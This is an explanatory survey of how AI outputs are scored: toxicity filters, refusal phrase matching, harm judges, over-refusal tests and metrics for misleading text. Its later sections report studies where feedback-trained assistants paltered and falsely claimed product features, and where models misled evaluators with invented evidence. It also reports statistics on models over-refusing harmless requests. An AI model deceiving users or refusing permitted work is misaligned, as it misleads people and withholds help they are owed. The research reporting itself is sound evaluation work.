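Other filters treat identity terms in a similar way. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) examined about 73,000 web sentences that at least one of four training-data filters had flagged. A list of sexual words used in one well-known filter matched 76.8 percent of the sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 48.5 percent of those that mentioned cisgender people. It matched 61.4 percent of the sentences that mentioned women and 47.3 percent of those that mentioned men. These rates are high because every sentence had already failed some filter. The gaps don't prove that the filters were wrong, because pornographic sites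 may mention some groups more often than others.

To check the filters against human judgement, the researchers asked two linguistics students which of 500 sentences they would remove from a training collection. The students would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged. That figure is probably too high for ordinary text, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. But some of the filters' mistakes are plain, as when a classifier trained on comments released by Jigsaw flagged a sentence about how doctors scrape rough skin to examine a wart.

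### When the model behind the score changes

Jigsaw sometimes retrained Perspective without telling its users, so the same text could get different scores from different versions. Jigsaw had good reasons to update it, since slang changes and the earlier versions had known biases.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers ask language models to continue. When its creators scored the openings in 2020, Perspective rated 21,744 of them as toxic. In February 2023 it rated only 11,676 of the same openings as toxic, a fall of 46 percent. (The paper's text says 49 percent, but its own counts give the lower figure.)

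They also rescored the stored outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a widely used benchmark. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 models moved up or down the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd. The models with the lowest toxicity hardly moved, so the original ranking was still a fair guide to the best ones.

Retraining can also make a new safety technique look better than it is. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs from UDDIA, a method for reducing toxicity published a few months earlier, the average worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2 to 23.6 percent. A researcher who scored a new method in 2023 and compared it with UDDIA's published figure could therefore have reported an improvement that came entirely from Jigsaw's update. Rescoring all the texts at the same time avoids this problem.

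That remedy will soon be unavailable for Perspective. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that the service will stay active until 31 December 2026 and that the company won't help users move to a replacement. It cites advances in AI and falling demand for a separate tool of this kind. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets to preserve some basis for comparison. After the shutdown, researchers will have no way to obtain comparable scores for texts outside that collection.

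The obvious replacements share some of its weaknesses. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, and according to its documentation it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". However, anyone can keep a fixed copy of it. OpenAI offers a free moderation service, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that users call it by a name that always refers to the latest version, so scores could again change without warning.

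### Metric or judgement?

A toxicity score is meant to judge content, because the model that produces it is trained to predict human readers' ratings. Whether it does so depends on what the model learned from those ratings. If most of the texts rated toxic contained insults, the model could predict the ratings quite well by recognising the insults, and its score would then behave much like a count of words from a list.

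One way to test whether a score reflects a text's content or only its wording is to change the words while keeping the meaning. The score should stay the same, but Perspective's score for one insult fell from 0.97 to 0.10 when the insult was translated. Another way is to keep the words and change their purpose, as when a victim repeats an insult word for word to report it. The score should then change, but it can't, because Perspective receives only the text, without the speaker, the target or the earlier conversation.

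Newer safety classifiers come closer to judging content. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues tested three, each a language model with about 8 billion parameters trained to check text against a list of harms. They compared the classifiers' verdicts with the list of sexual words using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two systems agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Two of the classifiers had a kappa of about 0.50 and the third 0.25. Sexual text usually contains sexual words, so some agreement is expected and these values don't show that the classifiers merely look for such words. All three also flagged an advertisement for webcam performers that the word list and the other filters missed. Some classifiers of this type can assess a reply together with the request that prompted it, which gives them context that Perspective lacked.

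### What a cheap score is good for

Perspective was free, responded in about a tenth of a second and at its peak handled 500 million requests a day. No team of human readers could match that speed or volume, and reading abuse all day can cause lasting psychological harm. Perspective's accuracy was poor on realistic samples of hate speech, but according to Hartmann and colleagues it still did better on them than the classifiers academic researchers had built.

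Small classifiers are also much faster than large language models. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes one called Celadon, trained on 600,000 texts labelled mainly by Llama 3.1 8B. Celadon checks 100,000 texts in 5 minutes, compared with 3.4 hours for Llama, with comparable performance. It will tend to repeat Llama's mistakes.

Many uses of toxicity scores need only a ranking. For its model, *Apertus* (2025) scored web documents in nine languages and removed the 5 percent with the highest toxicity scores in each language. If the German scores were all 0.1 too high, this rule would still remove the same documents, whereas a fixed threshold would remove more. However, the rule removes 5 percent even from a clean collection. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) used a fixed threshold for its Portuguese collection, but stored the 2.9 million documents that scored above it separately instead of deleting them.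 It also kept the score with each of the other 372 million documents, so later users can choose their own threshold.

Wrongly dropping one web page from a training collection does little damage, far less than wrongly deleting someone's post. But the damage grows when the errors all affect the same people. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, a classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments removed 0.9 percent of the mentions of Western women and 0.3 percent of those of Western men. Removing toxic text also doesn't reliably produce a polite model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering out text about biological threats gave a model lasting protection against misuse, but that filtering hasn't worked as well against toxicity. The paper suggests this is because dangerous science requires precise knowledge that a model can lack, while abuse doesn't.

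A toxicity score can also determine which texts get a check that takes more computing. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a set of tools for preparing training data, first scores each text with Detoxify. In its example settings, it accepts texts that score below 0.1, rejects those above 0.5, and sends only the rest to an LLM judge. This saves a great deal of computing, but texts that Detoxify wrongly scores below 0.1 or above 0.5 never reach the judge. A courteous argument for stripping an ethnic group of its rights may score below 0.1, and a friendly message full of swear words may score above 0.5. To find out how often this happens, an operator would also have to send the judge a random sample of the accepted and rejected texts.

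## Does the wording of a reply show whether it gives harmful help?

Toxicity scores mostly pick up abusive language, so they will usually miss a polite reply that helps someone do harm. To find out how often a model gives such help, developers send it requests it ought to refuse and count the replies that comply. The simplest way to do this is to search each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and to count every reply without one as harmful and the rest as refusals.

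Glass and Miron (2026), in *CompOrca*, report that most studies using phrase matching rely on a list of thirteen phrases from 2023, often unchanged. Phrase matching is no longer the most common way to measure harmful replies. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers that test models with harmful requests. Of these, 14 used phrase matching, 35 used LLM judges and 39 used trained classifiers, and some used more than one method.

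### How phrase matching goes wrong

Suppose a bakery tells its chat assistant never to reveal its gingerbread recipe, and a customer asks for it. Leaking a recipe isn't dangerous, but phrase matching fails here in the same ways as it does with dangerous requests.

| Reply | Phrase matching counts it as | Does it reveal the recipe? |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, but I can't share that." | Refusal | No |
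| "That one stays in the family. Have you tried our shortbread?" | Harmful | No |
| "I'm sorry your last batch was dry. Mix 300 g of flour with…" (the full recipe follows) | Refusal | Yes |
| "Sure, here is the recipe:" (nothing follows) | Harmful | No |

Only the first reply gets the right label. The wrong labels on the second and fourth make the assistant look less safe than it is, and the wrong label on the third makes it look safer. These errors can partly cancel out when the labels are totaled.

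Searching for refusal phrases can also misclassify jokes. In an example from Wan and colleagues, someone asks a model for fake news, and the model writes an obviously silly headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that the story is false. The reply counts as harmful because it contains no refusal phrase.

### Unsafe, relevant and useful

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *HarmMetric Eval*, a benchmark for methods of measuring harm, define a harmful reply by three conditions. Some part of the reply must meet all of them:

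- **Unsafe:** taken together with the request, its intent or possible effect is dangerous, toxic, unethical or illegal.
- **Relevant:** it addresses the request.
- **Useful:** it gives sound help that could achieve the goal of the request.

A reply is harmful if any part of it gives harmful help, so a working answer surrounded by warnings is still harmful. For example, if the harm is revealing a gingerbread recipe, offering shortbread instead isn't unsafe, and "Sure, here is the recipe:" is relevant but not useful on its own. Judging whether instructions are useful can take expert knowledge, because they may look convincing and still not work.

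The first version of the benchmark has 238 harmful requests, each with four harmful replies and eight harmless ones. Three of the harmless replies are safe: a refusal, a warning against the idea, and a suggested alternative. Another three are off topic because they answer different harmful requests. The last two are useless. One repeats the request, and the other is an affirmation such as "Sure, here is" with nothing after it.

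Methods earn credit for scoring harmful replies above harmless ones to the same request, so a yes-or-no classifier can be compared with a judge that gives marks out of ten. In the first version, a method got full credit for a request only if its lowest score for a harmful reply was above its highest score for a harmless one. A tie with an off-topic or useless reply earned half credit, and a tie with a safe reply earned nothing.

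A revised version from 2026 has more than 3,500 pairs of requests and replies and tests about 20 existing methods, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Method | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Phrase matching | At or near 0 |
| Best existing trained classifier | 0.613 |
| Best existing LLM judge | 0.750 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.823 |

(The paper's text attributes the 0.823 to a classifier, but its table gives that score to ROUGE-1 recall.)

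Phrase matching could score near 0 even if it labelled many replies correctly, because under the first version's rule, one mistake about a safe reply lost all credit for the request. The 2023 phrase list ranked all four harmful replies above the refusal for 49 percent of requests, above the warning for 30 percent, and above the alternative suggestion for only 5 percent. Alternative suggestions often contain no refusal phrase. The word "illegal", which phrase lists treat as a sign of refusal, appeared in at least one harmful reply for 18.1 percent of the requests.

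### Why word overlap beat the judges

ROUGE's high score is surprising because ROUGE-1 recall measures only the share of a reference answer's words that appear in the reply, in any order. Each request in this test came with harmful reference answers, so high overlap counted as a sign of harm.

The LLM judges lost most of their points on empty affirmations. They often rated a reply such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" as harmful when no guide followed, even if their instructions told them to consider the level of detail. On these replies, ROUGE-1 recall scored 0.976 in the revised version, compared with 0.632 for the best existing judge.

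ROUGE can get these cases right just because the replies are short. Suppose the reference answer is a gingerbread recipe of 120 different words. The reply "Sure, here is the gingerbread recipe:" has six words, so its recall is at most 6/120, or 0.05. A full recipe that shares only 40 words with the reference has a recall of 0.33. The off-topic replies are longer, but the words they share with the reference are mostly common ones such as "the" and "with". A reply on the same subject will also share words such as "ginger" and "oven".

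Several other results fit this explanation. Among the versions of ROUGE, recall did best and precision did much worse. Precision divides by the length of the reply rather than the reference, so the six-word empty affirmation has a precision of 1 if all its words occur in the reference.

Similarity of topic isn't enough to identify harmful help either. In the first version, BERT similarity, which compares numerical representations of whole texts, ranked the harmful replies above the off-topic ones for every request, but above the repeated request for only about 3 percent of requests. A repeated request is on topic but gives no help. ROUGE also did worse than the judges on warnings, which discuss the request without helping. The ordinary F1 version of ROUGE-1 scored 0.878 on these, while the three judges that used a general-purpose model scored at least 0.996.

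The benchmark's two kinds of useless reply don't include a long, detailed answer that fails. A gingerbread recipe with salt in place of sugar would share almost every word with the reference, so it would get a high ROUGE score and be counted as highly revealing. A reply that reveals the secret can also get a low score. If the secret is a pinch of black pepper, the reply "It's the usual recipe plus black pepper" reveals it in seven words but has very low recall.

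Yang and colleagues also used ROUGE to train a classifier, with 200 examples labelled using ROUGE scores and 100 labelled by people. It scored 0.896 on their benchmark, HarmMetric Eval, far above the best existing classifier's 0.613. On a separate set of replies from another benchmark, HarmBench, it agreed with human labels 82.9 percent of the time, compared with 82.5 percent for HarmBench's own classifier. The large lead on HarmMetric Eval had almost disappeared, though HarmBench's classifier may have had an advantage on its own benchmark. The HarmBench comparison didn't include ROUGE itself.

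Measuring overlap with a harmful reference answer can therefore help a tester catch empty replies that a judge overrates. This doesn't show that ROUGE can recognise harm in general, and an operator checking replies to new requests won't have a harmful reference answer for each one. Yang and colleagues also tried changing the judge's instructions. They had a judge check whether the reply added anything useful to what the request already contained, and let it answer "uncertain". This judge scored 0.786 overall, higher than the other judges but lower than ROUGE-1 recall, and only 0.679 on empty affirmations.

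### Phrase matching on real refusals

HarmMetric Eval deliberately includes many difficult replies. Wan and colleagues tested eight methods on a more ordinary collection, 1,040 replies from two older models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. One of the researchers labelled the replies by hand and found 48 harmful ones. Four of the methods did as follows:

| Method | Harmful replies found, out of 48 | Harmless replies counted as harmful |
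|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 41 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 45 | 20 |
| HarmBench's classifier | 27 | 6 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 13 | 45 |

Phrase matching did much better here than its score near 0 suggests. Most of the replies were easy to classify, and all eight methods agreed that 918 were harmless. The moderation service, which checks a reply without the request, wrongly flagged 32 Llama-3 replies that phrase matching correctly identified as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

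The choice of method can also change which model looks safer. By the human labels, 4.2 percent of Llama-2's replies and 5.0 percent of Llama-3's were harmful, a difference that could easily be due to chance. HarmBench's classifier flagged 4.4 percent of Llama-2's replies and 1.9 percent of Llama-3's, while the moderation service flagged 3.5 and 7.7 percent. The human labels are only a rough standard, because they come from one person who sometimes couldn't tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false.

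Newer models word their refusals differently from older ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and had another model classify the replies. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90 percent of their refusals, while those from early 2026 apologised in 0 to 4 percent. One refusal from Claude Opus 4.6 begins "I'm not going to help with this", which contains neither an apology nor the word "cannot". Across all the models, about 10 percent of refusals were implicit, so the reader had to infer that the model was declining. In some replies, the model said it was refusing and then gave the help anyway.

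*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) measured how many refusals a longer list misses. Two people labelled 200 replies from 32 models and identified 94 refusals. A list of 31 phrases found 53 of them and missed 41, mostly because those refusals were worded indirectly. It also wrongly flagged about four other replies. A tester who treated every unflagged reply as compliance would count about 143 compliant replies, when the true number was 106.

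Even punctuation can affect the count. The search pattern in *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) at first missed some replies because they used a curly apostrophe in "can't" and the pattern contained a straight one. The researchers fixed this by converting all apostrophes to one form, and checked nearly all the uncertain matches by hand.

Phrase matching still works well when refusals follow a few templates. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a panel of LLM judges on 150 replies to requests about protein design. The two methods agreed on 97.3 percent of the replies, and in all four disagreements phrase matching missed a hedged refusal. Some refusals came from a filter outside the model and had no wording to search, so the program had to count blocked replies separately.

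### Refusals of harmless requests

A model can also refuse requests that it should answer, which researchers call over-refusal. A harm classifier can't measure this. As *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out, a refusal of a harmless request is safe text, so the classifier correctly labels it safe but misses the failure to help. Phrase matching at least looks for refusals, and many studies of over-refusal have used it.

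Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill a Python process", and 200 unsafe ones for comparison. They labelled the replies of five models both by hand and by phrase matching. By hand count, GPT-4 fully or partly refused 8.4 percent of the safe questions, but phrase matching gave 13.2 percent. For example, phrase matching counted an answer about how to dispose of a dead hamster as a refusal because it began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". For one version of Llama 2, phrase matching gave too low a figure, 48.4 percent instead of 59.6. It still ranked the five models in the same order as the hand labels.

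More recent tests on XSTest questions also found phrase matching usable but less accurate than the alternatives. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching agreed with the human labels on 90.0 percent of replies, and a trained classifier called WildGuard agreed on 96.3 percent. The best of seven methods in *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) agreed with human labels on 95.1 percent, while two human annotators agreed with each other on 97.9 percent.

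Accuracy can be much lower for technical work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. The search patterns it used to identify refusals included warnings such as "could be used for" and "potentially malicious", which can easily occur in a helpful answer about security. Three people checked 200 replies and counted 35 percent as refusals, while the patterns flagged 50 percent. The two sets of labels agreed on 80 percent of the replies, so the patterns wrongly flagged 35 replies and missed 5 refusals.

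Campbell and colleagues conclude that their refusal rates are upper bounds, but this may not be true for the collection as a whole. The patterns flagged only 12.2 percent of all replies, so the checked sample seems to have contained a much larger share of flagged replies than the collection did. If the sample consisted of 100 flagged and 100 unflagged replies drawn at random, 65 percent of flagged replies and 5 percent of unflagged ones were refusals. At those rates, about 12 percent of the whole collection would be refusals, so the total could be about right even though about a third of the flagged replies weren't refusals.

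Phrase matching did worst in CompOrca, which labels 4.2 million examples used to train models to follow instructions. Glass and Miron ran an LLM judge over the collection five times and compared its unanimous labels with matches from the 2023 phrase list. Only 12.6 percent of the examples the list flagged were failures to answer, and it caught only 6.3 percent of all such failures. Phrases such as "I cannot" often occur in normal answers.

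This was a harder task than the one the list was made for. Only 1.28 percent of the examples were unanimous failures to answer, so even a low rate of false alarms would outnumber the correct detections. The judge also counted as a failure to answer any reply that didn't provide what was requested, including a statement that a passage didn't contain the answer. Glass and Miron acknowledge that the list was meant to detect a narrower kind of refusal.

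Studies also differ in how they classify replies that refuse and help at once. Asked in XSTest about good ways of killing time at an airport, a Llama 2 model said it couldn't promote harmful activities and then suggested safe ways to pass the time. *Which Words a Model Fears* would classify this as an explicit refusal, because its definition depends on whether the model says it won't help. CompOrca would classify it as compliance, because the user received the suggestions. XSTest has a third category, partial refusal, which phrase matching can't separate from full refusal.

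Partial help is common, and a count of refusals and non-refusals does not show it. In RefusalBench, 15.8 percent of replies addressed the task but left out important parts or added explicit caveats. For requests involving the most dangerous toxins and organisms, half of the 18 leading models rarely refused outright but gave a substantial share of these partial replies.

Weidener and colleagues also scored each model by subtracting its refusal rate on harmless requests from its refusal rate on these sensitive ones. A model that refuses 90 percent of both scores 0, while one that refuses 80 percent of the sensitive requests and 5 percent of the harmless ones scores 0.75. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. The score shows whether a model treats the two groups differently, but not whether its refusals are right, because even the sensitive requests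 described legitimate research.

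## Can a metric find text that misleads without saying anything false?

A text can mislead by omission without containing any false statement, insult or dangerous instruction that a program could detect. Output metrics can detect some features that often accompany misleading text, such as many claims packed into a conversation. But a series of true sentences can leave the reader with a false belief without changing any of these metrics.

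### Five ways to mislead with true sentences

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides the misleading language of AI assistants into several types, including paltering and weasel words. Paltering is using true statements to create a false impression. Weasel words are vague phrases, such as "many experts say", that nobody can check. Other researchers have studied omissions, overgeneralised conclusions and misplaced confidence. The paltering example below comes from Liang and colleagues.

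| Form | Example | What a reader may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Selective omission | A hotel description says the beach is five minutes away, but not that this is by motorway | The beach is a short walk away |
| Paltering | "Historically, the fund has demonstrated strong returns", with no mention of its high risks | The fund is a safe investment |
| Vague attribution | "Many experts recommend this mattress" | Independent specialists have compared mattresses and prefer this one |
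| Overgeneralisation | A study found that 60 students remembered more after a nap, and the summary says "naps improve memory" | Naps help everyone |
| Misplaced confidence | A model guesses the year a bridge opened, happens to be right, and states it flatly | The model's other dates are equally reliable |

Accidental omission and paltering (deliberately misleading someone with true statements) can produce identical text. For example, a model may accidentally drop an important fact when it shortens a document. Some researchers count only paltering as deception. The labelling rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), for instance, require evidence of an attempt to mislead and exclude harmless omissions. But a reader who loses money on a fund because of an omission is no better off if it was accidental.

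Even detectors that use a model's internal states may not cover true but misleading statements. *Telling FIBS* (2026) presents such a detector for statements the model believes to be false, and explicitly excludes misleading statements that are true.

### A true summary with a false conclusion

Suppose a company tests a new tablet for knee pain against a placebo, and a model summarises the trial for patients:

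> The trial enrolled 1,000 adults with knee pain. After twelve weeks, patients taking the tablet reported 30 percent less pain than before. Most of them said they would take it again. No serious side effects occurred.

Every sentence is true, but the summary omits another result from the trial report: "Patients taking a placebo reported 29 percent less pain." Most readers will conclude that the tablet works, when it did hardly better than the placebo. Adding the omitted sentence at the end would correct this, so a useful metric should give the summary a worse score without that sentence than with it.

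Perplexity may not detect a misleading omission. The placebo sentence comes last, so the four sentences before it have exactly the same token probabilities in both versions. Suppose each word is one token and the short version's 36 tokens have an average negative log-probability of 0.3, which gives a perplexity of 1.35. If the nine words of the placebo sentence average 0.5, the full version averages 0.34 and has a perplexity of 1.40. The full version is the honest one, but its higher perplexity would make it look slightly riskier.

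Agreement between samples doesn't separate the misleading summary from the honest one either. If the model leaves out the placebo group every time, ten samples all have the same meaning and the semantic entropy is zero. If it leaves the group out in five of the ten, the samples form two clusters of meaning and the entropy is 0.69. But the entropy is calculated once per request, so the misleading and honest summaries both get 0.69.

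A rule that treats longer answers as riskier would rate the misleading version as safer, because it has 36 words and the full version has 45. An overlap score drops when something is missing, but it doesn't measure how much the missing part matters. With the full version as the reference, the short one has a ROUGE-L F1 score of 72/81, or 0.89. The sentence about taking the tablet again also has nine words, so a summary that left it out and kept the placebo result would get the same score but mislead hardly anyone.

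Checking each sentence against the trial report doesn't help, because all four sentences are correct and the check doesn't cover the one that was left out. A metric's value could still change in a particular case, for example if the model happened to be less certain when it wrote the misleading version, but omitting a sentence need not change it.

### Comparing what a model believes with what it claims

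Liang and colleagues also proposed a number, the Bullshit Index, for how little a model's claims depend on its own estimate of the truth. They took the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. The index is

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

Here p is the model's belief that a statement is true, which the researchers measured by asking it a multiple-choice question and taking the probability of the first token of its answer. The value y is 1 if the model's response to the user describes the statement as true and 0 if it describes it as false, and r is the correlation between p and y.

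Suppose a shopping assistant gives four phones probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 of being waterproof. If it tells customers that only the first two are waterproof, the correlation is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it says that only the first and last are, the correlation is 0 and the index is 1. If it always says the opposite of what it believes, the correlation is −0.99 and the index is 0.01. A consistent liar therefore gets the same index as an honest assistant, and only the sign of the correlation differs.

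The researchers tested this in a simulated shop where the assistant had information about the products but the customer could see only the prices. Across 3,600 scenarios, the product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or came with no information about it. They compared small Llama models before and after training on human feedback that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. For Llama-3-8B, the share of replies claiming the feature rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent when the product lacked it, and from 20.9 to 84.5 percent when the assistant had no information. The index rose by 0.285, and the models' internal estimates suggested that training had weakened their commitment to reporting the truth more than it had confused them about it.

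The index can find claims that conflict with a model's beliefs, but computing it takes many claims, and it doesn't measure paltering. An assistant that praises a phone's camera and never mentions water has made no claim about whether the phone is waterproof, so there is nothing to compare with its belief. To measure paltering, Liang and colleagues had another model, o3-mini, judge the replies against a written description. By this measure, paltering in the shop increased by 57.8 percent after the training.

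They then estimated how much worse customers' purchases were when a reply contained each form of misleading language, holding the other forms constant. A negative number means a worse purchase:

| Form | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Paltering | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Claims without evidence | −0.58 | −0.53 |
| Weasel words | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| Flowery language with no content | 0.11 | 0.08 |

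After the training, paltering had the strongest link to bad purchases, while weasel words had no clear link. This limits the usefulness of phrase matching. A program can search for weasel words such as "many experts say", but paltering has no typical vocabulary because any true sentence can be used to mislead.

These figures depend on the AI judge, and people hardly agree on what counts as misleading. In two studies with 1,200 and 300 participants, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.03 to 0.18. The AI judge matched the majority's verdict 70 to 90 percent of the time, and always did when at least 80 percent of the participants agreed.

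### Summaries that claim too much

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries broadened a conclusion by dropping the limits on whom a result applied to, changing the past tense to the present, or turning a finding into a recommendation.

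In one example, a trial found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. In its summary, Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar control in this group. The summary left out the doses, the 26 weeks, the comparison with a placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index. A doctor could reasonably read it as evidence for long-term use, which a 26-week trial can't provide.

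Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. The number of summaries with such a conclusion was usually higher, and an instruction to avoid inaccuracies often made it higher still:

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

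Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical journal's news service. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The models are now old and differed greatly from one another, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current systems.

Changing "was associated" to "is associated" replaces one word, so it would barely affect an overlap score. A program designed to detect such changes could do better, because the three categories are largely grammatical. It could compare the tense of each conclusion with that of the original and flag differences. But it would also flag justified generalisations, which science needs. Peters and Chin-Yee measured only whether a summary went beyond its source, not whether the evidence supported the broader claim.

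A program that looked for hedges such as "suggests" or "may" would have rated many of the overbroad conclusions as careful, because they contained such words.

### Claim density, persuasion and accuracy

Some measurable traits can help identify misleading text, and the best evidence concerns the number of claims a model makes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political position before and after talking with a model that tried to change their minds. GPT-4o counted the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations, and a model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims. The counts correlated with those of professional fact-checkers at 0.87, and the accuracy ratings at 0.84.

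In one study, models told to rely on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight persuasion strategies tested, those that produced more claims also tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim.

The most persuasive models were also less accurate when they made more claims. When told to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62 percent of its claims were accurate. Without that instruction, it made fewer than 10, and 78 percent were accurate. That is more than nine inaccurate claims per conversation with the instruction, compared with about two at most without it. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so they can attribute the difference to the instruction.

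The inaccuracies don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. Training open models on successful conversations made their claims more accurate without changing how persuasive the models were. A high claim count can therefore come with either better or worse accuracy, depending on how developers train and instruct the model.

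Later experiments support this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders, including world champion debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent. The models persuaded better than every group of people, though some were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

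When the researchers limited the AI to messages as short and slow as a debater's, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it lost its advantage over coached debaters. This suggests that the volume of information matters, although the change in message length and speed may also have contributed.

Participants were poor at noticing inaccuracies. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. An operator therefore can't rely on user complaints to find inaccurate conversations. Claim counts could help choose which conversations to check first, because more claims create more opportunities for error.

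These metrics are much weaker evidence about any single text, because the strongest correlations compare averages for groups of conversations. A detailed, accurate explanation also contains many claims. In the knee tablet example, the honest summary contains one more claim than the misleading one.

### Length, hedging and readers' trust

Readers also take length as a sign of reliability. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and asked how likely each answer was to be right. When participants read the models' normal explanations, their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own probabilities, which the participants couldn't see, reached 0.75 to 0.78.

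In a second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third kind gave only the answer and a statement of certainty. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at recognising correct ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no explanation.

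Expressions of certainty had a more useful effect. People trusted an answer less when it began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". When the researchers kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Hedging can therefore inform readers if developers make it follow the model's confidence; otherwise, a count of hedges measures writing style. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, the AI used fewer hedges and fewer words of strong conviction than people did, and neither difference explained its advantage.

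Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval teaches models to earn trust they don't deserve. They trained a model to answer questions about long stories and had people judge its answers within three minutes. With one of the two reward systems they used, training raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 41.0 to 65.1 percent but hardly improved the model's accuracy. The trained model often defended its answers with selective or invented evidence.

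A later attempt to reproduce part of this work failed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training program had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable. The system that rewarded the answers was not given the stories, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right. When they used the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, and the misleading pattern disappeared.

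Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three training setups and didn't rerun the tests with people. In a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the original researchers argued that real evaluators also lack the time to check long documents. That fairly describes much human evaluation, but it means the result is evidence about training in which nobody can check the facts, not about human feedback in general. Liang and colleagues' shop is similar, since the customers giving feedback couldn't see the products' features.

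### Who wrote the text is another question

Commercial detectors of AI-written text can be very accurate. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and one open-source one on 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020, and on AI versions of each passage by four models. The best detector, Pangram, wrongly flagged at most 0.75 percent of the human passages in any of the six genres and missed at most 2 percent of the AI passages from any model. The open-source detector wrongly flagged 31 to 78 percent of the human passages, depending on the genre.

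But this accuracy is in telling whether a person or a model wrote a text. Jabarian and Imas instructed the models to keep the substance and structure of each human passage while changing the language. If a human review exaggerated how good a restaurant was, the AI version should have exaggerated it too, yet a perfect detector would flag only the AI version. If all of an operator's texts come from a model, a perfect authorship detector labels them all as AI-written, so its AUROC for finding the misleading ones is exactly 0.5.

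A text's origin matters when the text misleads people about who wrote it. A shop that posts machine-written customer reviews gives readers a false idea of how many customers liked the product, even if each review describes the product accurately. An authorship detector can help find those reviews, but it can't show whether the product is good.

### Looking for what is missing

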